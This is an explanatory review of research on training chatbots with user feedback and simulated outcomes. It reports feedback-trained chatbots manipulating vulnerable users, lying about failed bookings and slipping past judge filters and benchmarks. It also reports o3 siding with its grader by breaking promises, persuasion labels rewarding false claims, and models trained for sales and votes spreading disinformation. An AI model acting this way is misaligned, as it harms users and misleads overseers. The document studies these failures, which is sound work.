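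The paper shows the rates of harmful behaviour before and after training only as charts. The table describes the changes in words.

| Setting | What earned a high rating | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for the harmful habit or plan | Almost no harmful replies | Encouraged drug use, theft and violence, sometimes with practical advice |
| Failed bookings | Not mentioning the error | Usually admitted the problem | Claimed success, cast doubt on the user's plans or carried on as if nothing had failed |
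| Risky acts | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Some harmful advice | Left out the risks, so that users went ahead much more often |
| Political questions | Agreement | Already agreed often | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work to buy scratch cards. The trained chatbot approved of the plan and compared it to a loan.

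Williams and colleagues were surprised that this took only a few rounds. The chatbot's safety training discouraged such replies, and the loop could reinforce only what the chatbot happened to write. But among harmless replies, slightly more indulgent ones earned better ratings, and these small differences were apparently enough to start the process.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if a model can win their approval by harmful means. In the results above, every simulated user is gameable. This assumption is reasonable for bookings, where no user can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would prefer honest help.

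The researchers therefore split the therapy users into gameable and non-gameable groups. They told the simulator, for example, that gameable users wanted support for their overspending, while the others preferred replies that helped them change. Each opening also included notes from the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

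Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give harmful replies to them and appropriate ones to the rest. In one test, the researchers gave it the same message twice, with different notes about the sender, a restaurant owner called Mateo who had shouted at his staff and wife. When the notes described Mateo as open to feedback, the chatbot praised him for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. When the notes described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

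In a forum post with the same title as the paper, the researchers argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If this is right, a product with hundreds of millions of users could supply enough examples even if gameable users were very rare.

Selecting the best and worst conversations may also give a small group disproportionate influence. If the top sixteenth (6.25%) is chosen from all conversations together, and every gameable user is delighted, the 2% of users who are gameable supply 32% of the thumbs-up examples. Something similar could happen in a real product if dependent users rate replies more often than other users do.

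In further experiments, half of the users were gameable and the researchers changed the clues:

- Without memory notes, the chatbot could still tell the groups apart if their opening messages were clearly different. When the difference was subtle, it struggled after one message but managed after two.
- With identical opening messages, it had to rely on what users wrote next. It was harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.
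- When the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, it learned to target the users who liked red.

The chatbot learned faster from the colours than from descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people described as gullible. A chatbot can therefore learn to target users from any detail that predicts who will reward a harmful reply, even if that detail isn't an obvious sign of vulnerability.

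But clues that work when half of users are gameable may fail when only 2% are. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much from a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. The chatbot then gains on average only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are, even a weak clue is enough. If 2% are, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the chatbot needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The memory notes were probably that clear, but real users' messages may not be. In the conference version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) add that targeting depends partly on how easy gameable users are to identify.

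### Why average scores miss the harm

Suppose the chatbot gives harmful replies in 90% of conversations with gameable users and in none with other people. If 2% of users are gameable, 1.8% of all conversations contain harmful replies, and someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 16% chance of seeing none of them. Reading more conversations would lower that chance. Benchmarks have a more serious problem. If none of the prompts contain the clue that a user is gameable, the chatbot will behave normally on all of them, and adding more prompts like these won't reveal the harmful behavior.

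Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on three public benchmarks, where higher scores are worse. Two measure sycophancy by testing how much a user's stated opinion changes the model's quiz answers or its feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution. The third measures how often the model's sentence completions are toxic.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
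|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Failed bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original on all three, and the one that lied about bookings scored the same as the original. Yet the harmful behaviour spread beyond the situations in which the models had learned it. The model trained to give risky advice, for example, also lied about bookings.

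A reader of the forum post suggested running such tests with each user's memory included. The researchers replied that this would be affordable and would probably catch some of the harm, though not all. Only the company could do it, because outsiders can't see users' memories or private conversations. Carroll similarly said in a press interview excerpted by Slashdot that "the vast majority of users would only see reasonable answers."

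Asking the trained chatbot to reason before answering was not a reliable safeguard either. The reasoning occasionally described exploiting a user's weakness, but it usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, the chatbot recommended a drug in 19 of 20 attempts despite notes that thousands of doctors were certain it would kill the user. The training had not involved written reasoning, so the distorted reasoning was a side effect. However, the researchers had to use a prompt with repeated questions about motives, which may have influenced what the chatbot wrote.

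### Adding safety data

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Williams and colleagues took pairs from HH-RLHF and a similar dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and split them into good and bad examples for KTO. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but did little overall, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples.

Adding safety data also made the problem harder to notice. In the therapy setting, the model trained with safety data was about as harmful to users as the one trained without it, yet its toxicity score was a third of the original model's. The safety data had taught it to behave well on prompts like those in the benchmarks, while the users' ratings still rewarded harmful replies in therapy conversations.

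### Filtering with a judge model

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. For this check, the researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected replies as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked well in every setting.

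It failed in two ways. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed subtle manipulation. It usually caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, so the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. For example, when a user wanted a film festival pass, the chatbot suggested that reading so many subtitles might be tiring and that they should try a shorter film first. The judge's input included the failed booking and an instruction to count hiding an error as deception, but it still let such replies through. Users might never realise that the chatbot had talked them out of booking, although they would eventually discover a false booking.

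In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot learned to write them anyway. The researchers think it extrapolated from the replies that passed. Suppose the judge removes everything above 2 on the five-point scale. Among the remaining replies, those at 2 get better ratings than those at 1, so training makes the chatbot more indulgent. In the next round it writes more replies at 3 and 4. The judge removes these too, but training still favors replies at 2 over those at 1, so the chatbot keeps getting more indulgent. In the therapy setting, the judge eventually rejected almost every conversation.

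If this explanation is right, removing every harmful example from a dataset isn't enough. A developer must also make sure that slightly worse replies don't consistently beat slightly better ones. A judge may be more useful for checking replies before users see them, since it could recognise most of the harmful ones in these two settings. But this would not solve the problem with bookings and risky advice.

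In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compared such fixes to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each form of manipulation is removed. An audience member asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could exclude their feedback. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the traits that made users gameable sometimes appeared in the chatbot's reasoning. Excluding these users accurately would remove the incentive to target a minority, but it could not help with bookings, where every user is gameable.

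### Simulated users, unrealistic settings and small models

The most important objection is that the simulated users approved of harmful replies because the researchers had told them to. The experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback, but not how many people would give it. Williams and colleagues accept this, but argue that the 2% result makes the exact number less important. In their view, it is enough that some people reward validation, judge a reply before its consequences appear, can't see what the chatbot did, or deliberately encourage harmful behaviour.

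That assumption is plausible, especially as real users have praised chatbots for answering requests they should have refused. Some evidence suggests that real users also resemble the gameable ones in other ways. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, describes people who treat the AI as an authority and appear to use its scripts for personal decisions word for word. Conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time in the study's user feedback data, but the cause is uncertain, so the trend is not evidence that training on feedback caused the increase.

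Williams and colleagues did not test their method on real people because it would have been expensive and might have been unethical. They instead cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead annotators about factual and programming questions. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to game than annotators, since a chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. Wen's experiment supports the claim that models can learn to mislead real people, but it did not test whether models target vulnerable people.

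They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. This is weak evidence, because companion apps may attract more vulnerable users.

The researchers acknowledge that two of the settings were unrealistic, because the booking tool always failed and risky acts always turned out well. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. This defence is more convincing for bookings than for advice. Even if booking failures are rare, a false claim of success can still earn a better immediate rating than an honest apology. But if many users regretted following risky advice and said so in their ratings, training could discourage such advice.

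The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. That is still small, and the results do not show how a much larger model with stronger safety training would behave. The researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, particularly over long conversations. Their own attempts with up to ten turns did not support this, because training became unstable and harm was not much greater than with one or two turns.

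Later papers, such as *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), cite the result as evidence that training on feedback can cause manipulation. That paper also mentions newer remedies, such as rewards that specifically target deception. These citations do not replicate the result, however. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is a closer test because it used real people, and its visible effects were cheerfulness and unwanted goodbyes. But an average across all users could not have shown whether the chatbot treated a small group differently.

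### Does training teach models to side with the grader?

Williams and colleagues' chatbot may have learned only a set of habits, such as encouraging people whose notes call them dependent. More generally, a model could learn to work out what its grader rewards and do it regardless of what its users or developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They looked for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

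Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If both copies then wrote code in the style they associated with the grader, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to describe both preferences because a model told only about the grader might have assumed that users wanted the same style.

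Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier versions when the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the conflict was between two of the others, the results changed much less from earlier to later versions. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

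Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
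|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, which suggests that its honesty depended on the reward it expected. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, showed a similar pattern.

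This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also took a lot of adjustment to work, so a negative result on another model would be hard to interpret.

The grader was also an automated program, not a person. Højmark and colleagues caution that reward-seeking depends on the setting, and that a model trained on conversations may be most aware of what earns rewards in conversations. When a developer trains on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the user is in effect the grader, so siding with the grader would mean seeking the user's approval even against the user's interests. Their experiment did not test this, because its users and grader were separate.

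## Student answers, emotional relief and donations as DPO labels

The simulated users in the manipulation experiments rewarded a chatbot for replies they liked. Other researchers have labelled replies by their results: whether a student then answers correctly, whether a distressed person feels better, or how much someone gives to charity. They have turned all three measures into preference pairs for DPO, but language models played the student, the distressed person and the donor.

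### Giving credit to a single reply

Suppose a tutor chatbot sends ten replies before a student solves an equation. The third reply may have cleared up a misunderstanding, while the fifth was confusing and the rest made no difference. The correct answer doesn't show which reply helped, but DPO needs labels for individual replies. If a developer marked all ten replies as good because the conversation ended well, the confusing one would count as good too.

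One solution is to judge a tutor's reply only by how likely the student is to answer correctly straight afterwards. Nothing else happens between the reply and the answer, so it is clear which reply to credit. But this ignores later effects. A hard question may lead to a wrong answer now and a better understanding ten minutes later.

The other solution is to simulate the rest of the conversation several times from each reply and compare how often each reply leads to a good result. This accounts for a reply's later effects, but it takes many runs. Suppose one reply leads to success 60% of the time and the other 50%. With ten simulations for each, the worse reply will succeed more often about one time in four, and with a hundred for each, about one time in fifteen.

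*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tutoring chatbots, describes the same trade-off. Rewards for each step are easier to learn from but also easier to game. Delayed outcomes are closer to real learning but noisier and more dependent on the simulator.

### A mathematics tutor trained on predicted answers

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) predicted the student's next step. They used MathDial, a set of conversations in which a tutor helps a student correct a wrong solution to a maths word problem. For each tutor turn they collected four candidate replies: the human tutor's own, one from GPT-4o, and one from each of two small Llama models. Of the three models, only GPT-4o was given the criteria for a good reply in its instructions. The smaller Llama model was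 used mainly to supply bad examples.

Each candidate received a score:

score = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

- y is the predicted probability that the student's next answer will be correct.
- r is a rating of the teaching, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- λ sets how much the predicted answer counts. The researchers normally used 0.5.

The prediction came from LLMKT, a language model trained as a student model. It uses the conversation so far to estimate how well the student has mastered each skill the tutor's question requires, then combines these estimates into a probability. GPT-4o gave each reply a teaching rating from 1 to 10. It was instructed to consider whether the reply was accurate, helped the student move forward, identified the mistake, gave a useful hint, held back the final answer and was encouraging.

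Two candidates became a preference pair only if their scores differed by more than 0.1. Four candidates per turn make six possible pairs, and the researchers kept 9,662 pairs from about 3,080 turns, so this threshold removed roughly half. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GPT-4o's replies, then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

In the paper's example, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half-dozen, and a student has to find the profit on 50 dozen. The student has worked out that a dozen sells for $60, but thinks all of it is profit. The table shows three possible replies. The combined scores assume λ = 0.5 and a teaching rating divided by ten.

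| Reply | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Teaching rating | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutor: points out that the strawberries cost money and asks the student to try again | 0.33 | 4 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o: works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total | 0.59 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Trained tutor: asks for the cost of half a dozen, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" | 0.84 | 10 | 0.92 |

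The first two replies differ by 0.43, so GPT-4o's would be the chosen reply and the human tutor's the rejected one. The model wrote the third reply after training.

GPT-4o gave its own reply full marks, even though the reply states the profit on half a dozen and leaves the student only multiplication. The trained tutor reveals less, and its question about the cost of half a dozen is a sensible next step. But the student only has to divide 50 by 2 to answer it, and could say "$25" without knowing the difference between income and profit.

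### Higher predictions and easier questions

On new conversations, the average predicted chance of a correct student answer was 0.65 for the trained tutor's replies, 0.49 for GPT-4o's and 0.45 for the human tutors'. The same Llama model scored 0.47 before DPO. The trained tutor's average teaching rating was 9.37, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40.

The researchers also tried five values of λ, the weight on the predicted answer, from 0 to 1. Raising λ generally raised predicted correctness and lowered the teaching rating. But predicted correctness did not improve further when λ rose from 0.75 to 1, and the teaching rating got worse when λ fell from 0.25 to 0. Scarlatos and colleagues think a little of each signal may help with the other, although reversals this small could also be due to chance. They suggest a value between 0.5 and 0.75.

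A tutor can raise the chance of a correct answer by explaining something well or by asking an easier question, and the prediction rewards both equally. Scarlatos and colleagues report that the trained tutor raised its score mainly by setting concrete, manageable tasks. Some were simple arithmetic, but most were harder, such as working out how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB a minute. Breaking a problem into small steps is often good teaching, especially when a student is stuck. But the predicted answer doesn't show whether a small step is helpful or trivial, and the example suggests that the teaching rating doesn't reliably show this either.

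The gain from 0.47 to 0.65 is also weaker evidence than it looks because LLMKT both labelled the training pairs and scored the finished tutor. In earlier tests, LLMKT gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one 76% of the time. That accuracy is useful, but the tests didn't include replies from a tutor trained to raise LLMKT's predictions, so some of the gain may come from exploiting LLMKT's mistakes.

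No real students took part at any stage. Even in MathDial, crowdworkers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students, so LLMKT's accuracy on these conversations measures how well it predicts another language model. Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students the most significant limitation of their work.

### Raters who could not agree

Two university students compared replies from human tutors, GPT-4o and the trained tutor at 50 points in ten conversations, without knowing the source of each reply. They ranked the replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. The trained tutor had the best average rank, at 1.75, compared with 2.12 for the human tutors and 2.13 for GPT-4o. It also had the best average teaching score, at 8.55 out of 10, compared with 8.07 for GPT-4o and 7.36 for the human tutors.

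But the two raters hardly agreed about which replies would lead to correct answers. Their rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.06, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They put two replies in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. LLMKT agreed with them about as little, with a τ of 0.08.

Averaging many rankings can reveal a real difference even when individual rankings are this noisy, and Scarlatos and colleagues report that the trained tutor's lead was statistically significant. But they took five consecutive turns from each conversation, and judgements about the same conversation are not independent, so the lead is probably less certain than the test implies. They attribute the low agreement to the subjective task and to many near-ties between replies. If people can't tell by reading which reply will help a student, testing the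 replies on students is even more important.

### Testing the simulated student on a new problem

Ending with a test that the tutor doesn't choose is one way to stop it from gaining by asking easy questions. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor on whole simulated conversations and rewarded it if the student could then solve the original problem. They used reinforcement learning, which makes every reply in a successful conversation somewhat more likely. This method doesn't need to identify which reply helped, because over many conversations the useful replies should appear more often in the successful ones.

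However, the simulated student could still read the tutor's messages during the test. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) points out that the easiest way to raise this reward was to tell the student the answer. The earlier method therefore needed a penalty for giving answers away, and the result depended on the balance between penalty and reward.

Macina and colleagues changed the test so that the student got a new problem of the same type and could see only its own side of the conversation. The reward was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. For example, if a student solved such problems 40% of the time before the lesson and 55% afterwards, it gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so the reward was 0.25.

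Even with this test, a tutor rewarded only for the student's gain gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. When the researchers also penalised false statements and giving away solutions, the share fell to 31%. The student's average gain was nearly the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. The simulated student seems to have done as well by copying a solution as by working it out, so rewarding gain alone would not train the tutor to stop giving solutions away. This comparison used one training run of a small model, but it suggests that a better test is not enough to make a tutor teach.

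Training also made the largest tutor stop asking students to work independently. Asking them to do so helps over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one, and simulating the rest of a conversation doesn't measure anything that happens after the conversation ends.

### How realistic are simulated students?

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared simulated students' messages with what real middle-school students wrote at the same point in about 2,000 tutoring conversations. Language models told to act like students gave too many correct answers. When the real student had made a mistake, these models made the same one at most 3% of the time, unless their instructions described the student's behaviour in that conversation. Models fine-tuned on real conversations made the same mistake only 5% to 8% of the time.

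Nobody could predict every mistake a student makes, so 100% is not a realistic target. But a tutor trained with such students gets little practice with real students' mistakes. The researchers recommend A/B tests with real students before a wide release.

A better student simulator may produce a better tutor. *StudentSim* (2026) trained chess tutors with different rewards and had eight people rate them in an expert study. The tutor trained with a specially built student simulator got higher ratings than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. These ratings measured opinions of the tutors, not whether anyone's chess improved.

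### Trials with real students

Only 10 of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed measured whether people learned, and only one met their standard for testing learning on new material or after a delay. Later trials with real students tested different kinds of tutor from the one trained on LLMKT's predictions, but they help to show how well a correct next answer indicates learning.

The most relevant study is *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi. It included 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a student got a question wrong, the platform offered a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching. Human tutors checked each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it, and approved 76% with almost no changes.

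| Support after a wrong answer | Then answered the same question correctly | Answered the first question on the next topic correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat hints by 26 points on the next answer but by less than 5 points on the next topic, so a label based on the next answer would have greatly overstated how much the tutors helped with later work. It would also have missed most of the possible difference between LearnLM and the human tutors, which was 1.8 points on the next answer and 5.5 points on the next topic. The 5.5-point difference is uncertain (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4 points).

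*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) found that students learned the skills they practised better when a chatbot stepped in after each mistake and guided them to the correct answer. Personalised explanations of their mistakes had no detectable benefit over generic ones. The guided students spent nearly twice as long practising, which may account for some of their progress. They also reported less frustration.

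The longest of these trials used students' conversations to help choose their exercises rather than the chatbot's replies. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 770 high-school students in Taipei who took a five-month programming course. All of them had the same chatbot. For half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of the next exercise, based partly on a language model's assessment of how seriously the student was trying and how productive the chats were. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile.

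They also spent more time on the platform, which could statistically account for almost the whole gain. Chung and colleagues caution that they did not assign study time at random, so it may not be the cause. Still, use and learning increased together in this course, where students spent the time solving exercises.

### Searching for replies that end in relief or a donation

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, simulated the rest of the conversation. They trained one chatbot to give emotional support in Chinese and another to persuade people in English to donate to charity. They call both outcomes, a change in feelings and a sum of money, "user engagement", although neither measures how much people use a chatbot.

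The donation is the amount, up to $2, that the simulated user agrees to give in the last message. For emotional support, the simulator describes the user's feelings and thoughts at every turn, and the conversation counts as a success if an automatic text search finds nothing negative in the last description. Elsewhere, the paper defines success as the user having expressed all their negative feelings. The two definitions differ because a user can express all their negative feelings and still feel bad.

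The researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is one way the conversation could continue. The search repeats four steps:

1. It picks a promising reply somewhere in the tree.
2. The user simulator answers, and the chatbot writes three possible next replies.
3. The conversation continues until it ends or reaches a maximum length.
4. Every chatbot reply on the way to a successful ending gets credit for it.

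After many rounds, each reply's success rate is its total credit divided by the number of times the search has tried it. Two replies to the same conversation with different success rates can then form a preference pair.

In the first step, the search has to balance replies that have worked well against those it has hardly tried. It picks the reply with the highest value of

success rate + √2 × √(ln(visits to the chatbot's previous reply) / visits to this reply)

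Suppose the search has visited the previous reply 12 times. From there it tried reply A ten times with six successes, and reply B twice with one success. A's value is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, and B's is 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1. The search tries B next because two attempts are too few to judge how good B is.

The tree would soon become too large, so the researchers kept at most 81 branches at each depth. For emotional support, they kept those in which the chatbot had best guessed the simulated user's feelings. For donations, they kept those in which the user's messages sounded most positive. The final pairs therefore also depend on these proxies, and a branch with a blunt reply that upset the user at first but helped later might have been dropped early.

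The table shows the results of 128 new simulated conversations. For comparison, the researchers used a reward model trained on the preference data to choose the best of three replies from the original chatbot.

| Chatbot | Successful emotional support | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 64% | $0.58 |
| Best of three | 66% | $0.73 |
| After DPO | 80% | $1.29 |

Conversations stayed about the same length, at around 39 turns for emotional support and 19 for donations, so the chatbot did not get better results by making them longer. But a user simulator also played the users in this test, so the chatbot may partly have learned what works on simulators.

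### Ties between human raters and the search

Two people checked 160 of the pairs for each task, choosing the better reply or calling a tie. Their choices and the search's labels agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.67 for emotional support and 0.59 for donations. When a rater disagreed with the search's label, the rater had often called a tie.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters could not foresee how the conversation would develop. In one pair, a student who has lost interest in schoolwork mentions enjoying drawing. The chosen reply asks about a happy moment while drawing, and the rejected one suggests setting aside time to draw. Both seem reasonable, and it is hard to tell from the text which would bring more relief twenty turns later.

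The raters may also have been right that there was no real difference. Two equally good replies will often have different success rates by chance after only a few simulated endings. A quirk of the simulator can also favour one of them, however many endings the researchers generate.

The donation data also contain a label that rewards a false statement. In the paper's example, the user thanks the chatbot for some information. The rejected reply is "You're welcome!" In the chosen reply, the chatbot says "I think I will donate $2" and asks the user to do the same. A human fundraiser could say this truthfully, but a chatbot has no money to give. The reply was chosen because it led to donations, and the amount donated doesn't measure honesty.

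Real people tried only the emotional-support chatbot, so the larger donations come entirely from simulation. Five participants used the new chatbot or the original version for a week whenever they felt bad, which produced 19 usable conversations. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated the new version's supportiveness at 7.4 and the original's at 7.0, a difference far too small to rule out chance with so few conversations. Participants found that both versions asked too many questions and gave no direct suggestions.

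### CollabLLM: looking a few turns ahead

A developer can also simulate just the next few turns. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did this to train a chatbot that helps people write documents, program and solve maths problems. The result that matters is a good document, a working program or a correct solution rather than a change in the user. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user for a few more turns, and the conversation gets a score:

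score = success at the task − a penalty for length + a rating for interactivity

A language model gives the interactivity rating. The reward for a reply is its average score over the simulated continuations, and a high-scoring and a low-scoring reply to the same message form a DPO pair.

Simulating later turns can change which reply is labelled as better. For example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A writes the code immediately but adds steps the user didn't request, such as removing common words. Reply B first asks what the user wants. A judge of helpfulness prefers A because it looks more complete. Both replies score zero on a test of the code, since A's code is wrong and B contains none. After two or three simulated turns, B scores much higher because the user's answers have led to correct code. In a test on document writing, simulating two turns gave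 a good balance between results and computation.

Training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate from 9% to 13% on the programming tasks and from 11% to 16.5% on difficult maths problems, and it shortened the conversations. Telling the original model to ask questions raised the rates to 11% and 12.5%. After training on programming alone, the model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions in an unrelated test, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. Meta's training on heart reactions, by contrast, halved the number of follow-up questions.

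Wu and colleagues then tested the model on 201 real people, who wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original Llama and finished 10.4% faster. 57% of them scored their own document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original. Some complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

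This is much better evidence than a test on simulated users, and it shows that training on simulated conversations can carry over to real ones. But the participants were crowdworkers writing on set topics, and only they rated their documents, as soon as they had finished.

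## Sales, votes and likes: training models to win an audience

Like the donations that simulated users agreed to make, a sale, a vote or a like mainly benefits whoever sent the message, whereas a correct solution or a finished document benefits the person talking to the chatbot. A misleading message can therefore succeed even if the reader would have been better off ignoring it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on simulated sales, votes and likes, and measured how often the models then wrote something misleading or harmful.

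### Twenty simulated customers

El and Zou used two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. In the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the other two tasks, it turned a candidate's biography into a campaign statement or a news article into a social media post. El and Zou instructed the models to write text that would win customers, votes or likes but stay faithful to the source.

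Each model wrote two versions of every text. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with short biographies, some of them film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each simulated person read both versions, wrote a reaction and picked one. None of them saw the original description, biography or article, so they could not tell whether the model had made something up.

The simulated customer read two pitches for the same product and had to choose one, without spending any money. The "outcome" was therefore a preference between two texts, much like a vote on Chatbot Arena.

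### Training on the winning text

El and Zou tried two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the text that most of the 20 people picked, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and trains the model to write the same again:

loss = −ln π(winner | source)

Here π is the probability under the model being trained. The losing text is not used, and a vote of 11 to 9 counts as much as one of 20 to 0.

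Text feedback adds a second task. The model also learns to predict what each of the 20 people wrote about the two texts:

loss = −ln π(winner | source) − λ × Σ ln π(reaction | source, both texts)

The sum runs over the 20 reactions, and λ sets their weight (El and Zou used 1). A customer might like a pitch's mention of battery life but find the rest too long. Learning to predict such comments could teach the model which parts of a pitch worked, and the customer's choice alone does not show this.

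Neither method is DPO, which El and Zou leave to future work.

### Gains and harms together

The trained models then competed with their untrained versions on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o checked the texts for several kinds of harm, and the table shows the share of texts in which it found each one. "RFT" stands for rejection fine-tuning and "TF" for text feedback.

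| Text and type of harm | Model | Win rate, RFT | Win rate, TF | Harm before training | Harm after RFT | Harm after TF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statements: disinformation | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
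| Campaign statements: populism | Qwen | same | same | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | same | same | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Posts: disinformation | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Posts: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | same | same | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | same | same | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The abstract presents these results in more striking terms. Its "6.3% increase in sales" is Llama's win rate of 56.3%, which is 6.3 points above half. Nobody measured sales. If two competing sellers both trained their models this way, neither would gain an advantage, but both might end up with more misleading pitches, which is the kind of race to the bottom that the title refers to.

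The abstract also combines results from different models. It pairs the 6.3% with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the 6.3% comes from rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

The largest figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, does come from the same model and training as the gain reported beside it. After training with text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. That increase is too large to attribute to chance. But Llama's disinformation fell by 29% with the same training, even though its posts also won more often. Most of the other changes are small. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation,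 for example, is about three more pitches in 1,024.

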